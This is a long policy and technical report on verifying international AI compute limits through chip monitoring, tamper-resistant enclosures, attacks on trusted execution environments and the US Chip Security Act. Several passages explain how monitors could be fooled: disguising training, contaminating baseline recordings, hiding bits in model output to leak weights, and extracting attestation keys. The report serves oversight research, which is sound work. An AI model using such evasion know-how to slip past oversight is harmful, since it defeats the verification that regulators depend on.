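To generate a random number, each side commits to a secret number, then both sides reveal their numbers and combine them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose honestly. Passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fiber, give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends. The owner can therefore confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that nobody has altered the hashes. Each side has to trust only its own processors and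 the physics of the splitter.

Hashes of very short messages could reveal what the messages say. If each hash covered a single token, inspectors could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens in a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or using one hash to cover many packets.

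By one estimate, a year of hashes for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fill 200 petabytes, and the owner's records would fill 1,260 petabytes. At early 2026 prices, the owner's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. These figures are deliberately pessimistic, and grouping packets could reduce them by several orders of magnitude. The gateway would delay traffic by perhaps 10 to 100 milliseconds.

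Nobody has yet reported a test of this design on real hardware. A Python simulation processed about 39 megabits per second, while a cluster of that size would send out roughly 320 gigabits per second, about 8,000 times as much. That gap looks possible to close, since engineers have built similar traffic-cleaning devices that run at 100 gigabits per second.

A harder problem is that an owner could hide information in a model's output, because models choose their words partly at random. Even when inspectors rerun the model with the same random numbers, small differences in arithmetic would let the owner hide about 0.1 bits per token. At full output, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Until someone closes this channel, inspectors cannot be sure that the gateway will keep a secretly trained model inside.

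The gateway also does not monitor traffic between the chips. Inspectors can only infer it from how much of the cluster's capacity the declared work would have used. If verified answers account for 95 percent of what 100,000 chips could have produced, the remaining 5 percent of capacity could still perform 10^25 FLOP in about two months. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps to the internal network.

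### Telling training from inference

Training and inference load a chip in different patterns, and classifiers can learn to tell them apart. Ansari describes one that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy when owners cooperated. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) cites two studies from the same year. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 percent by measuring the electric current a GPU draws, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent with readings from the chips' own sensors. But when the researchers disguised the training in ways the classifiers had not seen, detection fell as low as 43 percent in one study and 48 percent in the other. Gargiulo and Kulp brought detection back to at least 98 percent with an additional test.

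Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 during permitted work and flagged anything different, rather than teaching a model what forbidden work looks like. A sensor clamped around the power cable made the measurements, so they did not depend on software the owner controls. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 training episodes hidden within ordinary inference, with a typical delay of three seconds.

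The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips instead of responding to each alarm. The experiment used only one GPU and a model of 168 million parameters, and nobody tried to adapt the disguises to evade the detector.

The recordings of permitted work are the monitor's weak point. If inspectors forget to record one type of permitted work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which alert them to the mistake. But if some training gets into the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. In one test, adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work reduced detection of one hidden run to zero. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips run during recording.

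Measuring how much a cluster computed is harder than recognizing what kind of work it did. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much hidden computation a power meter could miss. The energy used per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. An owner can therefore do the declared work more efficiently than inspectors expect and use the saved energy for undeclared work. The table applies the paper's results from Nvidia A100s to the 10,000-chip cluster, assuming the same fractions hold for its chips.

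| What the inspectors have | Hidden work, as a share of the cluster's peak capacity | Hidden FLOP in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect power meter, worst case in theory | 116% | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| A perfect power meter, against a cheating schedule the researchers constructed | At least 41% | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| The meter, the ability to rerun the declared work under the observed conditions, and the tightest other restrictions | 5.9% | 1.5 × 10^24 |

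The share can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. If a power meter were the only check, a cheater could complete a hidden 10^25 FLOP run within a month. Under the tightest restrictions, the same run would take over six months. Power measurements are therefore useful mainly in combination with recomputation.

The hardwired pause would still have a loophole even with a perfect classifier, because a sensor would correctly label much of the computing in reinforcement learning as inference.

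### Many sites, inexact arithmetic and hidden chips

An owner can keep each site below a compute limit while the total exceeds it. If five data centers each report a run of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, inspectors who visit each one separately will find no violation, even if all five trained the same model and together used 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. Ansari notes that each cloud company's records cover only its own customers, and that classifiers become less accurate when training is spread over several providers. Inspectors could compare weight snapshots from different sites, or use FLOP tables sent with the data. Petrie and Aarne think that delaying outside data by even a few seconds might make such joint training much slower.

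Recomputation may not reproduce a result exactly, because computers round numbers, which makes the result depend on the order of operations. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Large clusters may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so an honest rerun rarely produces exactly the same weights. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, and cheaters can hide deviations within that tolerance.

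Inference is becoming easier to repeat exactly. Cankaya and colleagues report that this is already possible on the same hardware with the same software and the same grouping of requests. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software for its V4 model that makes results repeatable however requests are grouped, apparently with little loss of speed. Data center owners would have to log the hardware, software and grouping used, and inspectors would need either identical chips or a program that reproduces their rounding exactly.

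None of these methods can check chips that inspectors don't know about. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists large stockpiles of chips without the controls as one way to get around an agreement. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The cluster in the example is right at that limit, and a cluster half its size could do the same work in two months. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the world's frontier chips, although it looked only for large sites. Finding the rest is largely a task for inspectors and intelligence agencies.

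The efficiency gains that would shorten a hardwired pause also weaken a fixed limit. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years 1,250 chips could do in a month the work that once took 10,000. That cluster would draw a little over one megawatt. Lowering the limit to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP would keep the rule equally strict, but inspectors would have to find sites far too small for satellites to detect reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as limits fall, while monitoring known chips remains manageable.

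### Computation does not reveal intent

A company searching its own software for flaws and an intruder searching the same software can run the same model on the same code. The chips then perform the same operations until someone writes a patch or launches an attack, which may happen on another computer. Until then, more accurate measurements of the computation would not distinguish the two searches.

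Reading the content of the work could help a little. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running inside the data center could review the logs for disguised violations without sending anything out. It might detect a prompt asking how to break into a named hospital's network. But intruders can claim to own the software they examine, and honest security researchers write working attacks to prove that a flaw is serious. A rule strict enough to block the intruders would also stop much of the defensive work.

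Chips can enforce limits on the amount of computing, the size of a cluster or possibly the choice of model, but these limits apply equally to attackers and defenders, so chips cannot select for defensive use of AI. To favor defenders, somebody has to decide who gets access and when, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations first.

This weakens the hope that verification would let states distinguish offensive from defensive AI, as they can in Jervis's more stable worlds. Verification can distinguish permitted from prohibited computing. That may be enough if rivals agree to treat very large training runs as preparation for a threat, much as nuclear inspectors treat highly enriched uranium. It would not reassure a state that fears how its rival is using models both sides are allowed to have.

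Testing a model would give more direct evidence of danger than counting operations. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could let outside auditors evaluate a model without access to its weights. In principle, the owner would load the encrypted model into a trusted execution environment, and the auditor would load an encrypted test. The environment would release only the score and an attestation of which model and test produced it, so both the weights and the test would stay secret.

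O'Gara and colleagues present this as a future use of the hardware. Choi and colleagues have run their checks, but on models whose weights and data they could read in full. The UK's AISI tests frontier models before release by agreement with their developers, which depends on more trust than rival governments have in each other. Even a fully private test would measure only what a model can do. A high score at finding software flaws would reassure a state that expected the owner to fix them but alarm one that expected an attack.

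## Protecting the hardware against tampering

The owner of an AI chip has physical access to it for years, and under an international agreement that owner may be a state with its own laboratories. The owner can destroy a few hundred chips while learning how to attack them, then try again on another. A skilled owner might copy the signing key, reset an operation counter, or disconnect the processor that checks the rules. Proofs about that processor's software would not prevent this, because they assume the hardware works as designed. O'Gara and colleagues consider strong protection against physical attack, possibly by states, essential to every mechanism of this kind.

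### Covert and overt adversaries

The protection a chip needs depends on whether the risk of detection would deter its owner from tampering. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to escape detection, from overt adversaries, who break the rules openly.

A company under domestic regulation would normally be a covert adversary. It would have to confine the secret to a few trusted employees, and it could tamper only with chips it could plausibly report as lost. But the fear of whistleblowers is not enough by itself to prevent cheating, since dozens of Volkswagen employees helped rig the company's cars to pass emissions tests. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to tampering if it were secretly violating a treaty, and thousands if it had openly abandoned one.

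Tamper evidence, meaning a casing that reliably shows when somebody has opened it, is enough against a covert adversary. Engineers could adapt the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take two to ten person-years and could be ready in one to three years.

Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but even a poor seal makes it risky to tamper with many chips. Suppose an owner has opened and resealed all 10,000 of its chips, and an inspector recognizes only one resealed chip in ten. Checking 50 chips at random would still have a 99.5 percent chance of exposing the owner. If the owner had opened only ten chips, the chance would be about 0.5 percent. Both figures assume that the inspector's misses are independent, but an owner who has learned to restore the seal perfectly would pass every inspection.

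A seal that reveals tampering does not deter a state that has already announced its withdrawal. Guarantees about future use therefore need tamper response, which disables the chip before the owner can remove the rules it enforces. Tamper response is much harder to build than a seal because it has to work without an inspector present, against an owner who has had thousands of identical units to practice on.

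### What an enclosure contains

The oldest sensor is a conductive mesh. Engineers embed a long, winding conductor in the walls of the casing, and a circuit continuously measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance. Cutting or shifting the conductor changes the reading.

Radio sensing monitors the space inside the casing. Antennas measure how radio waves bounce around in it, and a foreign object changes the pattern. Petrie and Aarne note that researchers had tested the prototype only with metal probes. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) raises a more serious problem. The original design assumed that attackers could not predict how their tampering would affect the signal, but a determined attacker might build or simulate a copy of the casing and practice on it, and the owner of a large data center would not need to build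 one.

Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage changes and unusual temperatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting many sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot defeat the system by disabling one part.

The sensors also have to work while the chip is unplugged or in transit, so they need a backup battery. An empty battery has to count as tampering, because otherwise an owner could disable the sensors by storing the chip until the battery ran out.

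A physically unclonable function (PUF), which needs no battery, derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences in a physical object, such as the mesh in the casing. Opening the casing alters the mesh, so the chip can no longer reconstruct its key. However, deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in about a millisecond, so a running chip may need both. Losing the key stops the chip only if the chip needs it, for instance to decrypt its firmware. Even then, one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak the decrypted firmware, which every opened chip could then use.

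When the sensors detect a breach, the hardware first erases all keys and stored data. This protects the owner's model from theft and prevents anyone from using the chip's identity to sign false statements. Each chip could also send frequent "all OK" signals, so that inspectors know to investigate any chip that stops sending them.

Erasing the keys does not destroy the computing circuits, and those may be all that a state leaving a treaty wants. Petrie and colleagues therefore include an option to disable the chip permanently. There are three main ways to do it:

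- Capacitors can send a damaging voltage through critical parts. This requires no change to the AI chip itself, so it suits retrofits.
- Designers can spread thousands or millions of one-time switches, called antifuses, through the chip, which works only while they have the right settings. This has to be part of the chip's design from the start.
- A reactive material on the chip's surface can destroy it with heat, although this is more experimental.

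A talk at the 2025 BSides Las Vegas security conference argued that physical destruction gives a stronger guarantee than erasing keys, and that existing industrial components could do it more cheaply than custom-made materials.

When the response to tampering is permanent, each false alarm costs the operator a chip. If one chip in 1,000 destroyed itself by mistake each year, an operator with 100,000 chips at $70,000 each would lose 100 of them a year, worth $7 million, or 0.1 percent of the fleet's purchase price. Operators would have more reason to fear a power fault or cooling failure that set off the sensors in an entire hall at once.

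### Heat and repairs

A sealed enclosure around an AI chip has to let out the chip's heat, which can reach 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. A thin protective layer between the chip and its cooler would keep the enclosure small, but it must conduct heat extremely well. If the layer added 0.01 °C per watt, a 1,200-watt chip would run 12 °C hotter.

The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure too. Air cooling then requires openings in the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling these with a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, and using radio sensors to monitor the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the wall, or a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop at the boundary. An engineer would still have to show that these designs work on a real accelerator.

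Repairs conflict with security even more directly, since an enclosure is most secure if nobody ever opens it. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which used 16,384 GPUs and was interrupted 419 times in 54 days. According to Petrie and Aarne, hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. That is about 0.13 hardware faults per GPU per year. The table applies this rate to enclosures of different sizes, which probably overstates how often they would need to be opened, since a restart fixes some faults and others are outside the GPU.

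| Enclosure | Chips inside | Hardware faults per year | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 0.13 | The manufacturer can add it early, and tampering takes advanced laboratory tools | It must fit each chip design closely and let the heat through |
| Server tray | 4 | 0.5 | It can follow standard dimensions | One faulty chip can put the others out of use |
| Rack | 72 | 10 | It needs less adaptation to each chip | One breach exposes 72 chips |
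| Building | 100,000 | 13,500 | It needs no change to the chips | Technicians must go in every day |

Operators could install spare chips inside a sealed rack. If every fault disabled one chip, ten spares would last about a year. Spares work in racks where all the chips connect through central switches, as in Nvidia's 72-chip system. Google's chips connect to their neighbors in a grid, so a failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

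Protecting the whole building is the quickest option. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for guarding valuable models, calls for radio shielding, shielded racks and entrances that admit one person at a time. It also requires accelerators to run only signed code and to decrypt data only internally.

Measures such as guards and doors are meant to stop people from stealing the owner's model. They don't stop an owner who employs the guards from tampering with the hardware, so a treaty would need the other side's cameras or inspectors in the building. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose for monitoring a data center's traffic would also need them, because an unmonitored owner could run another cable around it. Petrie and Aarne recommend combining layers of protection, since an outer enclosure makes it harder to bring tools near an inner one.

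### What certification covers

The best-known standard for such enclosures is the US government's FIPS 140, which covers devices that store and use cryptographic keys. Level 4, its highest, requires the device to detect penetration from any direction and erase its secrets. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with that rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines.

Nobody has publicly broken these four devices, but that is weak evidence that they would withstand a state, because an intelligence agency that broke one would keep it secret. Certification laboratories test a device against set requirements on a limited budget, whereas a state could spend years attacking one design. The certified devices are also small cryptographic processors, so their certification does not show that the same protection works around a chip that gives off 1,200 watts. Nor does the rating guarantee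 that the software inside is secure. Researchers extracted keys from an older IBM device through a software flaw, without opening the case.

The manufacturers publish little about how their enclosures work, and Petrie and Aarne think the enclosures' security depends partly on that secrecy. This would be awkward for a treaty, because a rival government would want to examine the design before trusting it. Petrie and Aarne describe hardware security as more offense-dominant than cryptography, and think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. They could not estimate the cost per device.

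Newer products are designed specifically for AI hardware. Cankaya and colleagues cite the website of the company TamperSec (Happel, 2026) as an example of enclosures for accelerators. In a job notice on LessWrong, jonathan h claims that TamperSec's product stops attackers from making nanometer-scale changes to a chip and from disabling governance mechanisms. The notice includes no test results, so the claim describes the company's goal, and only an independent attack on the product could show whether the product meets that goal.

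### Physical attacks on trusted execution environments

Commercial security for data center hardware does not include an enclosure. The proposals for verifying AI training in software depend on trusted execution environments (TEEs), which protect a running program by encrypting its memory. In 2025, two research groups demonstrated three cheap attacks that defeat TEEs when the attacker has physical access to the server.

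| Attack | What the attacker needed | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Brief access to the server's motherboard and a part costing under €50 | The secrecy of protected memory, including Intel attestation keys |
| WireTap | Access to the server's memory and equipment costing up to about $1,000 | Intel attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | The same kind of access, control of the operating system and less than $1,000 | Attestation on current Intel servers, secrets on current AMD servers, and Nvidia's GPU attestation |

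The prices for the first two attacks come from KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, and from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Both attacks applied to servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on the newest type, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) obtained the attestation signing key from a fully updated Intel machine with full trusted status. With it they could sign false attestations for any machine, and a verifier would have no sign that anything was wrong. The key also let them run GPU programs without protection while passing Nvidia's check. They did not have to open the GPU, because they could present another computer's GPU attestation as their own.

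Chipmakers replied that their products don't promise protection against these attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation because it also considers them out of scope, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Nvidia excludes physical attacks too, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. SecurityWeek reported that after Battering RAM, Intel urged customers to guard their machines and said an encryption feature on some of its processors can provide additional protection.

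The manufacturers' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who trusts the cloud company to keep strangers away from its servers. In treaty verification, however, the party under suspicion owns the building, has the machines and controls the operating system, so it already has everything these attacks require.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update cannot fix the memory encryption of current processors, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a real repair requires new hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes AMD's startup check against one earlier class of attack, the result of which appears in the machine's attestation, but the Battering RAM attack got past that kind of check.

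In the meantime, some TEE users have begun to accept only machines in known, guarded places. Chuang and colleagues describe location checks and lists of approved processors, while *TEE Anchor* proposes that organizations vouch for machines. These measures help when the organization is trustworthy, but they again require users to trust the operator, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

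The flexHEG design keeps the memory inside its enclosure, so an attacker would have to get through the casing before trying anything like the 2025 attacks. Those attacks are therefore only indirect evidence about a well-built enclosure, though they are strong evidence against relying on today's TEEs to restrain an owner.

### Tampering before delivery

An enclosure offers no protection if the chip inside was already compromised when the factory sealed it. States that sign an agreement may help design or manufacture the hardware, and they could add a weakness that only they know about. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a casing that a government has subtly designed to be vulnerable to one kind of laser. A simpler approach is to divert some chips before they get a guarantee processor. Building the processor into the AI chip makes this much harder.

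Cankaya and colleagues summarize a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others of ways to check that a factory has built the right chip. The threats include a malicious circuit block bought from another company, changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon, and a different chip swapped in during packaging. Nobody can patch these alterations once the chips are in use. Ilhan and others concluded that no single checking technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

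If the design is public, inspectors can strip randomly chosen chips down layer by layer and compare the circuits with the design. If 1 percent of chips have been altered, a sample of 300 gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, provided the inspectors would recognize the alteration. The inspection destroys the chips, so at $70,000 each, a sample of 300 would cost $21 million, or $21 for each chip in a fleet of a million. It would cost far less if the guarantee processor were a small separate part, because inspectors would need to destroy only that part. Inspectors should sample from working data centers as well as from the factory, because someone could swap parts after the chips leave the factory.

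Another option is to run the checks on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Its regular structure makes irregularities easier to see. Engineers can also choose among many equivalent configurations, so a factory cannot easily predict where to hide a useful alteration.

Using processors from three manufacturers and following the majority result protects against one dishonest supplier, but Petrie and Aarne warn that it may make sabotage easier, because any of the three could disrupt the chip. Tamper response adds to the danger of sabotage, because a hidden command that set off the destruction circuits would let one government instantly disable another's data centers. Designers could reduce the risk by connecting those circuits only to sensors inside the casing, with no way to trigger them from outside.

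The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose avoids these supply-chain problems in the monitoring device, because neither side has to trust the other's processors.

### The cost of breaking 10,000 chips

Stealing a model may require breaking only one device that holds it, but training a large model in violation of an agreement takes thousands of chips. For training, the cost of breaking each chip therefore matters more than whether anyone can break one. If removing the restrictions costs $100,000 per chip and the violator needs 10,000 chips, the total is $1 billion, on top of the price of the chips. A violator who could buy unrestricted chips for less than $100,000 above the usual price would do that instead.

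A determined state might pay $1 billion to tamper with the chips, but it would also need enough equipment and skilled staff. If each chip occupied a specialized machine for two days, 50 machines would take 400 days to process 10,000 chips. That would give inspectors and intelligence agencies time to notice.

The total depends heavily on how the attack scales. All the figures in the next table are invented and exclude the price of the chips the violator ends up using.

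| How the attack scales | Cost of 10,000 usable chips |
|---|---|
| Every chip costs $100,000 to break | $1 billion |
| The same, but half of the attempts destroy a $70,000 chip | $2.7 billion |
| The cost per chip falls by 20 percent each time the number broken doubles | About $76 million |
| Finding a reusable flaw costs $50 million, and using it costs $100 per chip | $51 million |
| One chip's key works for every chip | $100,000 |

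A tamper response that destroys the chip after a failed attempt can more than double the cost of breaking it. But attackers would cut that cost to less than a tenth with practice, even without a breakthrough. A security test that pays experts to break one unit doesn't measure this decline. It would be more useful to give them 50 units and record how quickly the time, cost and failure rate fall.

First estimates of an attack's cost can also be badly wrong. Earlier work estimated that the equipment for attacks like TEE.fail would cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from secondhand parts for less than $1,000. The equipment is reusable, so the cost per server is even lower.

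An extracted key is so damaging because copying it costs nothing. Intel's system accepted statements based on one machine's key as if they came from any genuine machine, so an attacker needed to extract only one key. Designers can limit the damage by giving each chip its own key and requiring verifiers to keep a register of them. A violator who used one key for 10,000 chips would then appear to have a single chip doing an impossible amount of work. To imitate 10,000 registered chips, the violator would have to extract 10,000 keys, which would bring the cost back toward the first row of the table. A secret that every chip shares, such as a key for decrypting firmware, would undo this protection.

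Separate keys do not protect against a reusable flaw, because an attacker can use it to extract each key with little effort. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind attestation on one generation of AMD server processors. A stronger casing would not stop such an attack. Formally verifying the guarantee processor's software could rule out many of the flaws that an attacker could exploit on every chip at once, but it would not cover mistakes in the physical design of the casing. Using several different enclosures would limit the effect of one such mistake to part of the fleet, although designers would then have to secure each version.

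The same distinction determines how much warning other states would get if a government openly broke an agreement. They might have a year to respond if its engineers had to open 10,000 casings one at a time, but only as long as it takes to install a program if the engineers already knew of a software flaw they could exploit on every chip.

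## Getting the mechanisms into law and into data centers

In early December 2026, leaders in the US Congress agreed to add the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking of exported AI chips, to the annual defense bill. Tracking would help authorities find smuggled chips but would not make any chip enforce a rule. Chips that can enforce rules would probably not replace older ones until the 2030s. No similar bill promotes formally verified software, so how widely it is adopted depends mostly on who pays for the proofs.

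### What the Chip Security Act would require

In June 2026, Bill Huizenga, the bill's Republican sponsor in the House, offered a detailed version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, a category that includes every country under a US arms embargo.

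The requirement covers advanced chips already subject to export controls, and computers containing them, but only those designed or marketed for data centers. It excludes ordinary central processors, network switch chips and everything inside the United States. It applies to companies that design chips, such as Nvidia, not to factories that only manufacture them.

Commerce could accept any of the following:

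- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic declarations by a US-headquartered company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- delay-based location checks using a trusted landmark server
- any other mechanism that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The bill's "attestations" are statements by a company, not signatures generated by a chip. Neither these statements nor audits require changes to hardware or firmware, so Commerce could carry out the law without any chip-based proof of location. It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

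The June text does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, or a feature that disables chips outside an approved area. The Secretary could also waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification, if they burdened US competitiveness too heavily and enough foreign chips were available without them.

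The main requirement would not apply to a chip that is already in a foreign data center and stays there. The Secretary could still verify where such chips are and record their locations and users, but would not have to.

The deadlines are longer than in the original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The last column assumes that the June text becomes law on January 1, 2027.

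| Step | Bill of May 2025 | Text of June 2026 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | No such step | 210 days | July 30, 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | No such step | 270 days | September 28, 2027 |
| Exported chips need a mechanism | 180 days | One year | January 1, 2028 |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | January 1, 2029 |
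| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory, within two years of the assessment | Optional, within two years of the assessment | January 1, 2031 |

The later stages matter most for hardware that checks or enforces rules. In 2025, the sponsors wanted Commerce to study workload verification and ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. The June text mentions neither, although the Secretary could still study other methods of preventing unauthorized use. Both versions would have Commerce estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms at scale, the figure that current debates about tampering most lack.

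### From the 2025 bill to the defense package

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill on May 8, 2025, and Huizenga introduced the House version a week later with seven cosponsors from both parties. Two months later the White House's AI Action Plan endorsed exploring location verification, Transformer reported. The bill also became more flexible. A July draft in House records listed audits and company certifications as acceptable mechanisms, and by the end of August the sponsors had extended the main deadline to one year.

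The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on March 26, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). The bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

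Supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Senate's version included the Chip Security Act, according to a November report in The Korea Times (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

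As of December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final version of an annual legislative package, but they had not released the package and neither chamber had voted on it. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last leader to approve the bill's inclusion, on December 3, according to the Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland. People familiar with the talks told her that negotiators had made only minimal changes to the bill. Passage looks likely, although Nvidia and the White House got a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the previous year's package.

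Two companion bills would affect how useful chip tracking is. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in foreign data centers, which a location check cannot detect. The Match Act would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. If it worked, fewer chips would come from factories outside the reach of US rules. Negotiators have softened the Match Act to let equipment makers service restricted machines in China with US permission.

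### Positions on tracking

The sponsors mainly argue that export controls mean little if nobody can tell where the chips went. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters need confidence that their chips don't end up with the Chinese military. Another Republican supporter, John Moolenaar, says that China's AI capabilities still depend heavily on American technology and illicit purchases, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The sponsors argue that better tracking would also help the industry, because the government could relax some export rules and approve larger shipments to partner countries.

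The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Location checks are indeed untested on owners who are trying to cheat, since the successful H100 trial used cooperative owners. The objection about feasibility is much harder to defend, because the Commerce Department could accept a simple count of chips at the customer's site.

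Nvidia may have thought so too. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could comply but never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this. In October the company was still calling the diversion of controlled products insignificant. On November 30, it began requiring some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software.

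The change followed a scandal described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, was under investigation for suspected chip smuggling. The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China's foreign ministry calls the espionage allegations unfounded. Huang resigned on November 12 but returned 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the board.

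Nvidia also created a chief compliance officer post that reports to Huang and the board, and backed legislation to give Commerce's new rules on remote access explicit legal authority, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. These commitments are useful because they can begin before any regulation takes effect, but Nvidia can drop them when public attention fades, and they do not bind its competitors. The Chip Security Act would cover every designer of the controlled chips and treat violations as breaches of export law.

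Chinese officials object to tracking itself. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company designed for the Chinese market, citing US lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors. Beijing has since accused the sponsors of the three 2026 bills of using trade and technology as weapons.

The Chinese worry has a technical basis, because a chip's owner cannot easily confirm that the signed firmware only answers location checks. Publishing the firmware's source code would help if customers could also check that their chips run that code. The bill's language on kill switches may also reassure some buyers, but it limits only what the law requires and would not stop a manufacturer from adding one.

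Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so owners could prepare for them. This is a serious weakness if inspectors only read serial numbers, because an owner could replace missing chips with relabeled ones. It would matter less if each chip had to sign a challenge on the spot. The bill requires neither surprise visits nor signatures, but Commerce could require both in its regulations.

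Rehman also objects to the deadlines and fears that basic checks in December 2027 may come too late, though she notes that the deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner. She also suggests making the register of chip locations and users mandatory, because inspectors could later use it to verify a treaty. Requiring the register would cost little compared with rebuilding the records years later, after many of the chips had changed hands.

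A reporting duty has also weakened. The March text that Rehman quotes required Commerce's final rule to mandate a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place. By June, the rule only "may include" this requirement. Without it, a company that discovered hundreds of chips had stopped responding would have no obligation under the new rule to tell anyone.

### Foster's licensing bill

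Tracking would let Commerce find a diverted chip but not disable it. Infobae reports that Foster therefore plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. The bill would require owners to have licenses to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its license before connecting.

The effect of licensing would depend on what an unlicensed chip could still do. If it only lost its connection to other chips, a smuggler could still run small models on it. If it stopped working completely, it would be worthless to smugglers, but a mistake by the license issuer could shut down a hospital's computers. Secure licensing needs memory that the owner cannot rewrite, so older chips might get only a weaker version in firmware.

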